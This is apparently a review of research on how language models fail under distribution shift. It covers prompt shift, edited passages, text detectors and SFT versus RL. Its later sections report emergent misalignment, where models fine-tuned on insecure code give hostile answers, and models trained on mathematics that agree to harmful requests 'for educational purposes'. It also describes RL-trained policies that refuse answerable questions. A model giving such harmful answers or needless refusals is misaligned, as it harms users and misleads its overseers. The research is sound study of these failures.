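To measure how far two sets of prompts differ, Seegmiller and Preum used MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 that is lower when the shift is larger. They took 1,000 prompts from each set and used the language model's internal signals to turn each prompt into a list of numbers. The calculation then groups similar prompts into clusters. Let *P* be the share of training prompts in each cluster and *Q* the share of new prompts. For a mixture *R* = *λP* + (1 − *λ*)*Q*, the distance of *P* from the mixture is

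KL(*P*‖*R*) = Σᵢ *P*ᵢ ln(*P*ᵢ/*R*ᵢ),

which is 0 when the two are identical and grows when clusters that are common in *P* are rare in *R*. The distance of *Q* from the mixture has the same form. As *λ* goes from 0 to 1, the points (e^(−*c* KL(*Q*‖*R*)), e^(−*c* KL(*P*‖*R*))), with *c* a fixed positive number, trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. If *P* and *Q* are equal, the area is 1. If no cluster contains prompts from both sets, it is close to 0.

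Pairs of random samples from WildChat had an average MAUVE of 0.96. The real shifts were much larger:

| Kind of shift | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied | Lost, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% | 54% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% | 98% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% | 99% |

The last column is calculated from the others, and a few per cent of the comparisons have no reported outcome.

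Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as an average loss of 73%, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the models lost to the oracle. It does not mean that accuracy fell by 73% or that 73% of the answers were bad. If the oracle's answer were always slightly better, the loss rate would be 100%, even though a user might hardly notice the difference.

Two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose 42% of comparisons, so a shift that did no harm would give a loss rate of about 42%, not zero. The loss rate for shifts in time was only slightly higher, at 44%. The average of 73% therefore combines a small disadvantage over time with losses in almost all comparisons across user groups and places. The disadvantage over time tended to grow with the delay. For instance, the smaller Qwen model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of comparisons on month 7 and won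 30%.

### Doubts about the size of the effect

The amount of shift, as measured by MAUVE, can't alone explain the differences in loss rates. Prompts differed less between user groups than over time, yet the loss rate between groups was twice as high. Prompts from California and Tokyo had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average over time, but the model trained on Tokyo data lost 77% of comparisons on Californian prompts.

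This is partly because the oracles for time were less specialized. The oracle for month 7 was trained on a random sample from months 0 to 7, so only about an eighth of its examples came from month 7, and many of the rest came from the same months as the training examples of the model it was compared with. For user groups and places, all of the oracle's examples came from the target. The loss rates for time therefore don't measure quite the same thing as those for user groups and places.

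Repeated prompts may also have helped the oracles. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts and noticed that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, such as one that asked for a very short reply to a given message and nothing else. Removing exact copies doesn't remove these variants, so one version could be in the oracle's training data and another among the test prompts. The oracle would then do better because it had trained on a few people's templates, even if it had learned little about the group as a whole. This could also affect the results for places, since two of the published sample prompts from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about American college sports and may well come from one person.

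But templates probably don't explain the whole advantage. The loss rate varied little across pairs of user groups (a standard deviation of about 4 points), even though some groups contained only people who sent few prompts a day. Testing on people who contributed nothing to either model's training data would show how much of the advantage comes from the group rather than from training on the same people.

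Bias in the judge, GPT-4o, is a less likely explanation. GPT-4o may prefer a certain style, but each pair of groups was compared in both directions, so a model with that style would have won both as the oracle and when tested on the other group's prompts. Models very rarely won on the other group's prompts. GPT-4o might also favour the first or second answer, despite being told to ignore the order. If that bias had decided the comparisons between groups, it should also have skewed the comparisons over time, which were nearly even.

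A few of the differences between places are also differences in language. The data was supposed to be English, but one of the sample prompts from Paris is in French.

Fine-tuning on prompts from a model's actual users very probably helps, but these doubts make 88% a poor estimate of how much. A larger model did not help with the shift between user groups, where the 14-billion-parameter Qwen lost 89% of comparisons and the 7-billion-parameter one lost 88%. The experiment trained only one model for each base model and training set, so it also can't show whether another seed would have done better under the same shift.

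### Passages that drift from their pretraining versions

Texts change even when the users and their questions stay the same. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) studied this using Wikipedia's edit history. They took passages from six question-answering datasets, collected edited versions that still contained the answer, and measured how close each version was in meaning to the Wikipedia text in a model's pretraining data. This comparison requires public training data, so they tested eight open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

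Wu and colleagues sorted the passages into ten bands of similarity. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was over 30% lower in the least similar band than in the most similar one. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 12.5%.

Random guessing would score about 50% on these two-answer questions. OLMo 2 could score as low as 12.5% because Wu and colleagues left out every question that a model answered correctly without seeing the passage. The remaining questions are mostly ones where the model's own guess is wrong, so a model that ignored the passage and repeated its guess would score close to 0%. The fall suggests that OLMo 2 relied more on its guess when the passage was less familiar, but it exaggerates how often the model would be wrong on an ordinary mix of questions.

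Heavily edited passages might also be harder to understand, so the team had people answer a sample of questions from each band in four of the datasets. Their accuracy did not consistently fall as similarity decreased. The models' scores fell less steeply on questions that require combining several facts. A line fitted to the results falls by 67 points over the full range of similarity on BoolQ, but by only 24 on HotpotQA, which consists of such questions.

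### Passages changed by a single edit

The same team also replaced benchmark passages with versions from Wikipedia's edit history and compared models' answers on the two versions. This tests changes that editors made for their own reasons, unlike deliberate rewording of questions. *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2026) reports that current models' performance dropped by up to 28.28%, while people's performance stayed stable.

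An earlier version of the study, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), shows how unusual the 28.28% is. The team first fine-tuned 16 BERT-like models on SQuAD and tested them on all the edited passages. Their scores barely changed. The largest relative fall was 3.06%, and only on questions that have an answer in the passage. The team then collected questions where the edits made these models fail into two challenge sets and tested newer models on those.

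| Model | Challenge set | Before the edit | After the edit | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | SQuAD 2.0 | 32.8% | 23.5% | −28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SQuAD 2.0 | 80.5% | 74.2% | −7.9% |
| GPT-4o | SQuAD 2.0 | 80.1% | 75.1% | −6.2% |
| GPT-4o | SQuAD 1.1 | 93.2% | 85.9% | −7.8% |

The headline figure is the relative fall of the worst model, which lost 9.3 points from an already low score. The questions come from a search for failures, so they can't show how often an edit hurts performance. The failures are partly shared across models, since GPT-4o had no role in selecting the questions and still did worse after the edits.

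Harmful edits were hard to predict from the type of change. Style corrections and added detail were both about as common among harmful edits as among harmless ones, and some vandalism even led models to the right answer. The position of the edit mattered more. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the failures, compared with 71.5% of the successes. Two people, with a third to settle disagreements, checked 210 of the harmful edits and judged that a reader could still find the correct answer in 86% of them.

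On seven other datasets, where the team didn't select for failures, 13 newer models lost on average between 4% of their scores, on BoolQ, and 22%, on DROP. The BoolQ loss is compatible with the much larger fall described above, because a single edit usually changes a passage far less than the difference between the most and least similar bands, and the team did not restrict this test to questions on which the model's guess was wrong. In DROP, the answer may depend on several numbers, so editing one can change the correct answer even when the old answer still appears in the passage. Some of the loss on DROP may therefore not be due to model errors.

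### Detectors of AI-written text

A shift in inputs can directly affect people when the model is a fine-tuned detector of AI-written text, since a false alarm may lead to an accusation of cheating. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on four benchmarks that contain both human and machine writing: IntelLabs (peer reviews), FAID (academic texts), and MAGE and MIRAGE (texts of many kinds). On held-out texts from the same benchmark, plain RoBERTa generally matched or beat detectors with more elaborate designs.

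Its scores on the other benchmarks were much lower. The table shows the share of machine-written texts each detector caught when its threshold allowed 1% of human texts to be wrongly flagged.

| Fine-tuned on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

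One possible remedy is to train a detector on several benchmarks at once. Shen and colleagues trained on three of the four benchmarks at a time and tested on the fourth. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Unseen benchmark | Trained on that benchmark | Best detector trained on one other | Best detector trained on the other three |
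|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| MAGE | 0.982 | 0.605 | 0.610 |
| FAID | 0.997 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| MIRAGE | 0.976 | 0.828 | 0.868 |

Pooling nearly closed the gap on peer reviews, where it was already small, but left a large gap on the other three benchmarks. On FAID, the pooled detector did worse than one trained on MIRAGE alone. Training on more varied data therefore doesn't guarantee better results on a source missing from that data.

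The detectors' scores also gave no useful warning that a text was unlike their training data. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues held out each of MAGE's ten subject areas in turn, training detectors on the other nine and testing them on the one held out. The detectors gave 60.4% of the human texts from unseen areas at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. Average AUROC was still 0.934, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a human text gets 0.97 and a machine text gets 0.999, the order is correct, but a detector with a fixed threshold of 0.95 would flag both as machine-written.

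Shen and colleagues found a large drop in performance, but they used a single seed for these experiments, so they could not measure how much the drop varies between runs.

### Source drop and target drop

A model may score lower on new data because that data is harder, so a lower score does not prove that the model generalises badly. The detector results suggest that MAGE's machine-written texts are harder to detect than IntelLabs's. The detector trained on MAGE caught only 80.1% of MAGE's machine-written texts, while the one trained on IntelLabs caught 99.9% of IntelLabs's.

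Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate the two explanations by using two reference points. The source drop is a model's score on its own domain minus its score on the new one. The target drop is the score of a model trained on the new domain minus the score of the model that comes from elsewhere. They illustrate the difference with three imaginary domains:

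| Trained on | Tested on | Source-trained model on source | Source-trained model on target | Target-trained model on target | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A | C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| C | B | 70 | 75 | 80 | −5 | 5 |

The model trained on A loses 15 points on both B and C. But it does better on C than a model trained on C, so C is a hard domain and the transfer has worked well. The model trained on C scores higher on B than on C, yet it is still 5 points below a model trained on B. A developer who looked only at the source drop would worry about the move from A to C and miss the problem in the move from C to B.

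The source drop always equals the target drop plus the difference between the two models' scores on their own domains. Effective robustness is a related correction that bases the expected score on other models' in-distribution results.

The same subtraction shows how much of the drop in the detectors' scores comes from harder data. On MAGE, the IntelLabs detector scores 96.5 points lower than on its own benchmark (the source drop) and 76.7 points lower than the MAGE detector (the target drop). MAGE's difficulty accounts for about 20 points and leaves most of the failure unexplained, although the MAGE detector was also a larger model. The MIRAGE detector scores 10.7 points higher on IntelLabs than on its own benchmark, but 10.8 points lower there than the IntelLabs detector. Seegmiller and Preum's comparison with an oracle also uses the target as its reference point, so harder prompts from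 some users can't explain their results.

Calderon and colleagues applied both measures to more than 14,000 shifts between topics, such as from book reviews to reviews of kitchen products. They tested 18 models on seven tasks, giving each topic within a task the same amount of training data. Here are the results of fine-tuning the larger RoBERTa for four of the tasks:

| Task | Mean score, same topic | Mean score, other topics | Largest source drop | Largest target drop |
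|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 95.8 | 92.8 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| Natural language inference | 89.3 | 87.8 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Sentiment about particular features | 73.3 | 49.4 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Answering questions | 82.0 | 81.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

Most average drops were small, but an ordinary change of topic can also lower scores sharply, as it did in the third task, finding the features that a review mentions and the opinion about each. In most tasks, fine-tuned models had both a source drop and a target drop in more than half of the shifts. Models given a few examples in the prompt usually had smaller drops, though they often started from a lower score.

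Calderon and colleagues conclude that a large source drop often reflects a move to a harder domain. In natural language inference, differences in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop and 6% of the variation in the target drop. Some of the 83% is built in, since the source drop includes the difference in difficulty by definition. But a model's score on a new topic correlated strongly with the score of a model trained on that topic (0.82) and slightly negatively with the first model's ID score (−0.28). They recommend reporting both drops, or the target drop if only one is possible. They also argue that test sets chosen for their difficulty make models look less robust than they are under ordinary changes of topic.

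The drawback of measuring a target drop is that it requires enough labelled data from the new domain to train a model on it. A team that has this data may no longer need a model trained on another domain.

### Differences that the text doesn't reveal

A team without labels from the new domain can try to predict its model's performance there by reweighting old test results. If long questions are four times as common among new users, each long question in the old test data counts four times as much. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) shows that such an estimate can be too optimistic because it corrects only for differences that the team's model can detect in the text.

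Text leaves out some relevant differences, such as who wrote or labelled it, and a model loses others when it turns the text into a list of numbers. Suppose that a model's accuracy depends on the length of a question and on whether an expert or a novice wrote it, but the team can see only the length.

| Question | Accuracy, experts | Accuracy, novices | Old users' average | New users' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
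| Short | 95% | 75% | 93% | 85% |
| Long | 85% | 65% | 83% | 75% |

Among the old users, 80% of questions are short, experts write 90% of both the short and the long questions, and overall accuracy is 91%. Among the new users, half of the questions are short, and experts write half of each kind. The team sees the change in length and uses the old accuracies on short and long questions to predict 0.5 × 93 + 0.5 × 83 = 88%. Accuracy among the new users is actually 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 75 = 80%, so the correction accounts for only 3 of the 11 points lost.

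Lin and colleagues derive a limit on this error. The estimated loss can differ from the true loss by at most *ρ C*_Y *C*_D *σν*. In the example, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and the five quantities have these values:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *σ* | Typical error when predicting the loss from the visible features | 0.283 |
| *ν* | Root mean square of the weights, which is larger when they are more uneven | 1.25 |
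| *C*_Y | How much of the remaining error in predicting the loss the hidden features explain | 0.212 |
| *C*_D | How much the hidden features add to the unevenness of the weights | 1.333 |
| *ρ* | How closely the hidden features' effects on the loss and on the weights go together | 0.8 |

Their product is 0.08, exactly the 8 points that the team missed. The team could calculate *σ* and *ν* from its own data, but the other three depend on who the experts are, which the team doesn't know. It would have to assume plausible values for those three and treat the result as a worst case.

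Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on competition problems from the MATH benchmark and on two sets of altered versions. One set changed details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning needed to solve the problems. The standard correction overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both sets, and by more when the reasoning had changed. GPT-4.1 had probably seen the original problems in training, and a correction based on a problem's wording can't fully account for that.

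In this test, Lin and colleagues already knew the true scores and increased the assumed strength of the hidden features until the worst case matched them. This shows that hidden features could explain the gap, but not that a team could have predicted its size. To make a real prediction, they suggest that a team hide some of the features it knows, measure how much worse the estimate gets, and use that to gauge how much the unknown features might matter. This will underestimate their effect if the unknown features matter more than any the team recorded.

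## Does the way a model is adapted change how it fails?

Most of the models described so far learned their task from labelled examples that changed their weights. Developers can also put solved examples in the prompt without changing the weights, or train a model by rewarding good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Both alternatives have a reputation for handling unfamiliar inputs better, based partly on comparisons in which the models also differed in size or training data.

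### Fine-tuning and examples in the prompt

Awadalla and colleagues found that models using in-context learning did better on new question-answering datasets than their SQuAD scores would suggest. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, point out that such comparisons usually set a very large prompted model against a much smaller fine-tuned one. They tested fine-tuning and in-context learning on the same seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with the same number of examples, usually 16. The fine-tuned models answered with the word "Yes" or "No", as the prompted models did, and had no new output layer.

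The examples came from MNLI or RTE, without the neutral pairs, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) test was the lexical overlap part of HANS. Each method had ten runs per model size, and the runs differed only in the choice of examples. The table shows how many percentage points higher fine-tuning's mean HANS accuracy was than the other method's at the same model size.

| Model size | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
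|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

At equal size, fine-tuning did about as well as in-context learning or better. Mosbach and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning was better for the 30-billion-parameter model, but the table doesn't support this. The table uses the checkpoint with the best in-distribution (ID) accuracy from each run. Fine-tuning looks stronger in their plots, where they chose each checkpoint by its HANS score. A prompted model can't have this advantage because it has no checkpoints to choose from.

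Prompting and fine-tuning were both unreliable. With MNLI examples in the prompt, the largest model did well on HANS in only 4 of 10 runs. Fine-tuned models also varied with the choice of examples, and within a single run HANS accuracy could change dramatically after about 75 training steps. Fifty randomly chosen HANS examples were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad.

Some of this instability must come from training on only 16 examples. With more examples, the larger models did better on HANS, while the smallest improved only on in-distribution inputs. Few-shot results are therefore a poor guide to how much a model fine-tuned on thousands of examples will vary.

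Fine-tuning might make a model less sensitive to the wording of a prompt. Raja and Vats (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* by having three small versions of GPT-2 label film reviews as positive or negative. Without fine-tuning, the models did about equally well with two wordings of the prompt and much worse with a third, which used "good" and "bad" as the labels. After fine-tuning on one wording, their accuracy was high on all three wordings.

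This is weak evidence. The fine-tuned models appear to have been classifiers that choose between two fixed outputs, so new label words couldn't affect them, whereas the prompted models had to write the right word. The prompted models were also close to chance, with 49 to 54% accuracy in a separate test with five examples. When a model has to write its answers, fine-tuning on a single prompt can make it more dependent on the wording, as a puzzle experiment described below shows.

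### Learned steps in new combinations

Developers often fine-tune models on worked solutions, called chains of thought, hoping the models will learn steps they can recombine. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this with an artificial task in which they controlled all the data given to the model.

The inputs are short strings of letters, each followed by codes for the operations to apply. Operation *f*₁ moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Operation *f*₂ moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. For *f*₁ followed by *f*₂, the model has to write the intermediate string, NCCY, and then the answer, CCYN.

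Zhao and colleagues first trained small models from scratch on some sequences of operations and tested them on others. In one experiment, they trained the models on *f*₁*f*₁, *f*₁*f*₂ and *f*₂*f*₁ and tested them on *f*₂*f*₂. The training data therefore included both operations in both positions, but not this pair. The researchers then fine-tuned two pretrained models on the same kind of data. The table gives the share of outputs that exactly matched the correct one.

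| Test | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Same sequences as in training | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of practised operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One practised operation and one new one | 0% | 0% |
| Only new operations | 0% | 0% |
| One step, after training on two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps, after training on two | 0% | 0.26% |

The standard deviations in these tests were at most 0.05 percentage points, so this is a fall in the average with almost no spread.

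On *f*₂*f*₂, the small models always wrote the intermediate string correctly but almost always gave the wrong answer. In training, *f*₁ had always followed when *f*₂ came first, so the models may have learned to apply *f*₁ after *f*₂ regardless of the second code. That rule would have produced no errors in training, but for APPL it would give PPLA and then CCYN instead of PLAP. The training data fit both this rule and the correct one of following the second code, which is a small case of underspecification.

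The models could answer correctly without following the instructions. Those trained only on *f*₁*f*₂ gave the right answer to every *f*₂*f*₁ question, but always with the wrong intermediate string. They were still applying the operations in the order they had learned in training, and for this pair the order doesn't affect the final answer. When Zhao and colleagues replaced *f*₁ with an operation that reverses the string, the order did affect the answer, and the models got every question wrong.

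### How far the artificial task reaches

The codes were arbitrary, so little of what the models had learned in pretraining could help them, and before fine-tuning they answered at random. In the length test, every training example had two steps, so nothing in the data indicated that the number of steps should match the number of codes. The results show that narrow fine-tuning can fail to teach a general procedure, even to a model with 14 billion parameters, but not that a model trained on many kinds of reasoning will fail whenever a problem is new.

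The failure was also easy to repair. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that included the missing combination, the model learned the combination quickly, even when only about 15 in every 100,000 examples used it.

They support their view with a theorem. If the loss on an example is between 0 and *B*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(ln(1/*δ*)/2*n*),

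where *n* is the number of training examples and Δ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This is only an upper limit. For a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, but the loss can't exceed *B* anyway. The theorem therefore allows a model to succeed completely on such inputs, and the case for failure depends on the experiments.

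In other experiments, reasoning did transfer. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* compares versions of Qwen3-14B-Base fine-tuned on three kinds of data, none of which covers programming or science.

| Training data | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long, checked reasoning | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
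| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Mathematics with lower-quality solutions | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

Even training on a simple arithmetic game improved programming, probably because the solutions demonstrated habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. The base model had already learned to program in pretraining, so it could apply those habits to programming. Pretraining provided no comparable knowledge for Zhao and colleagues' codes. Smaller models trained on the same long solutions improved little or got worse, and often just wrote longer answers.

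### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers. For a question *x* and an answer made of word pieces *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training minimises −Σₜ ln *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

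A common form of RL compares several answers to the same question. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, its weight in training is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. RL of this kind therefore depends on what the model can already produce.

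*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a navigation task and a card game in which the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The researchers started from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT. For the tests with changed rules, both methods used equal computation. The table gives scores after a change in the rules or the pictures.

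| Change after training | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game: face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, no longer as 10 | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation: "left" and "right" replace compass directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Card game from pictures: red suits replace black ones | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation from pictures: other cities replace New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

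RL improved every score, while SFT lowered every one. In the two tests with changed rules, SFT's losses account for most of the gap, as RL's gains were modest. The RL model could also revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. On the card game with changed rules, RL added 0.48 points with one round of checking and 5.99 points with ten rounds, using the same amount of computation.

RL's success also depended on how much SFT came before it. Without any SFT, the Llama model wrote rambling answers that earned no useful reward, and every RL run failed. RL also couldn't restore OOD performance after too much SFT, and the model kept applying the old card values.

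### Is the method or the data responsible?

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace much of the damage to the prompts used in SFT. They trained models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In ordinary SFT, every Sokoban prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts gave the moves other names, such as letters, and explained what each name meant.

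| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Original names | Letters | Arbitrary symbols | Original names, larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves only, fixed names | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on moves only, varied names | 91% | 92% | 84% | 9% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied names | 100% | 97% | 100% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 76% | 55% | 10% |

The model trained with fixed names could still play the game. It solved 93% of the puzzles in another test, where the prompt asked for new names but the game accepted only the old ones. It had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never changed in training. When the researchers replaced the names with random words that differed between training examples, the model had to use the instructions and could then handle new names too.

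Training on varied names didn't help with harder puzzles, but training on worked reasoning did. That reasoning came from a model already trained with RL on the same task, so the best SFT result still depended on RL. The researchers also chose checkpoints by their average score across the test conditions, which a developer without such tests couldn't do. The Llama model trained with RL reached only 43% on the puzzles it was trained for, so it is a weak baseline.

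Differences in the amount of data may explain another part of the gap. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other sets of tasks. RL raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct solution per question scored lower. But RL had used eight attempts per question, so Hou and colleagues enlarged the SFT data in stages.

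SFT on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the model had produced during RL, came close to the RL result. Adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, to match the total number of attempts during RL, made SFT do as well as RL or better. The wrong solutions may have helped because many of their intermediate steps were right. The best mixture took 90% of its solutions from the model trained with RL and 10% from a larger model, and SFT on this mixture beat RL on the other tasks.

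Some of the differences on those tasks may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the RL model scored 45.7% and the model trained by SFT on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the SFT model probably often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program recognised. This is still a failure to generalise, but it is different from failing to solve the problem.

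*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts RL's advantage for models that handle images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap. The replies to Chu and colleagues also improved SFT by changing its data. Together, these results suggest that SFT fails mainly when its examples are too uniform or too few. In practice, RL often has an advantage because the model keeps producing new and varied answers to learn from, whereas a developer using SFT has to collect that variety in advance.

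### When reinforcement learning narrows behaviour

RL can also make a model worse outside its training tasks. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models to show how this can happen. They describe a model's behaviour as a mixture of policies, each a complete way of responding to prompts. If policy *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* is

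π(*y*|*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ πᵢ(*y*|*x*).

In the main experiment, every prompt was a school science question with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of it. The questions were the same under both labels. One policy, Alice, answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. The other, Bob, does the reverse.

They first used SFT to teach a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model both policies, with 1,500 examples made from 375 questions, one for each combination of question, label and policy. After this training, the model began about half its answers with "I am Alice" and the rest with "I am Bob". They then applied RL only to questions with label A, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the model gave.

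| | Before RL | After RL on label A |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, label A | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy, label B | 40% | 0% |
| Answers as Alice | about 50% | nearly 100% |

These are means over five seeds. The original Gemma model scored 65.1% on such questions, so under label A, RL had mostly restored an existing ability. Under label B, the model refused questions it could have answered. RL on label B had the opposite effect.

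A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that RL can change only the weights, with *w*ᵢ = e^(*η*ᵢ)/Σⱼ e^(*η*ⱼ), and let *r*ᵢ be the average reward of policy *i* on the training tasks. Each *η*ᵢ then changes at the rate

*w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*),

where *R* is the average reward of the whole mixture. Policies that earn more than *R* gain weight and the others lose it. A policy's behaviour on other tasks doesn't appear in the formula, so it has no influence on which policy wins.

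The formula also applies to policies that do equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere. If two of them share the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight gains faster as long as worse policies remain, so a small initial difference can grow during training. In a real model, chance events earlier in training might create such differences, but this experiment didn't test that.

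An extension of the method used six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the rest. RL on labels A, D and F raised accuracy under those labels to about 60% and lowered it to zero under B, C and E. In another version, the labels were years, and each policy refused questions dated after its cut-off. RL on questions from 2025, and then on questions from 2026, made the model answer questions from each of those years in turn. Its accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout, because RL could only select among the policies in the mixture and none of them answered those questions.

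Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built these failures into their models, so the experiments can't show how often they arise in ordinary training. But the experiments explain how RL can generalise well in one case and badly in another. Chu and colleagues' starting model could already handle changed rules to some extent, whereas in the Alice and Bob model, every way of earning reward under label A came with a refusal under label B.

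### Effects on unrelated behaviour

Narrow training can also change a model's behavior in situations unrelated to the task. In the mathematics experiment described above, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. Their written reasoning sometimes justified an answer as "for educational purposes". The increase in willingness was much smaller when the training solutions left out the long reasoning.

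In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Later experiments show that the effect depends heavily on the model, the random seed, the question and the form of the training data.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares versions of 12 open models fine-tuned on insecure code with versions fine-tuned on secure code. For the five models that had a clear effect with at least one of two seeds, the table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored on alignment with each seed.

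| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (unclear) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (unclear) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (unclear) | 1.00 |

"Unclear" means that chance would produce a difference this large more than 5% of the time. None of the other seven models became reliably worse, though one of them had only one seed. Two seeds are too few to measure how much results vary between seeds, and some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks, since the first result for Llama-3.1-70B missed the 5% limit by only a tenth of a percentage point. The difference between models is more convincing because DeepSeek-V3.1 had a much larger effect than the others with both seeds.

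The answers vary within a single model too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives harmlessness scores for a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B trained on insecure code. When asked what it wished for, the model scored 100 every time before that training, but averaged 77.8 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 32.3. On a message that began "I feel bored", the mean fell from 100 to 83.0. Such large standard deviations mean some answers scored far below the average while many stayed near the top, so a tester who asked each question once could easily miss the change. Models fine-tuned from the same starting model tended to do better or worse on similar questions, though the pattern varied.

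The form of the training data also affects how a model fails. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes an experiment with three datasets: bad medical advice, unpopular tastes in art and insecure code. The experimenters kept the content the same but rewrote the prompts in another format, such as a request for advice or a coding task. This weakened the misalignment effect for every model and dataset tested, by 52.5% on average.

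### Fine-tuning as a test of what a model can do

Safety evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that it doesn't show when simply asked. If the ability appears, that is strong evidence that someone else could bring it out with similar training, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

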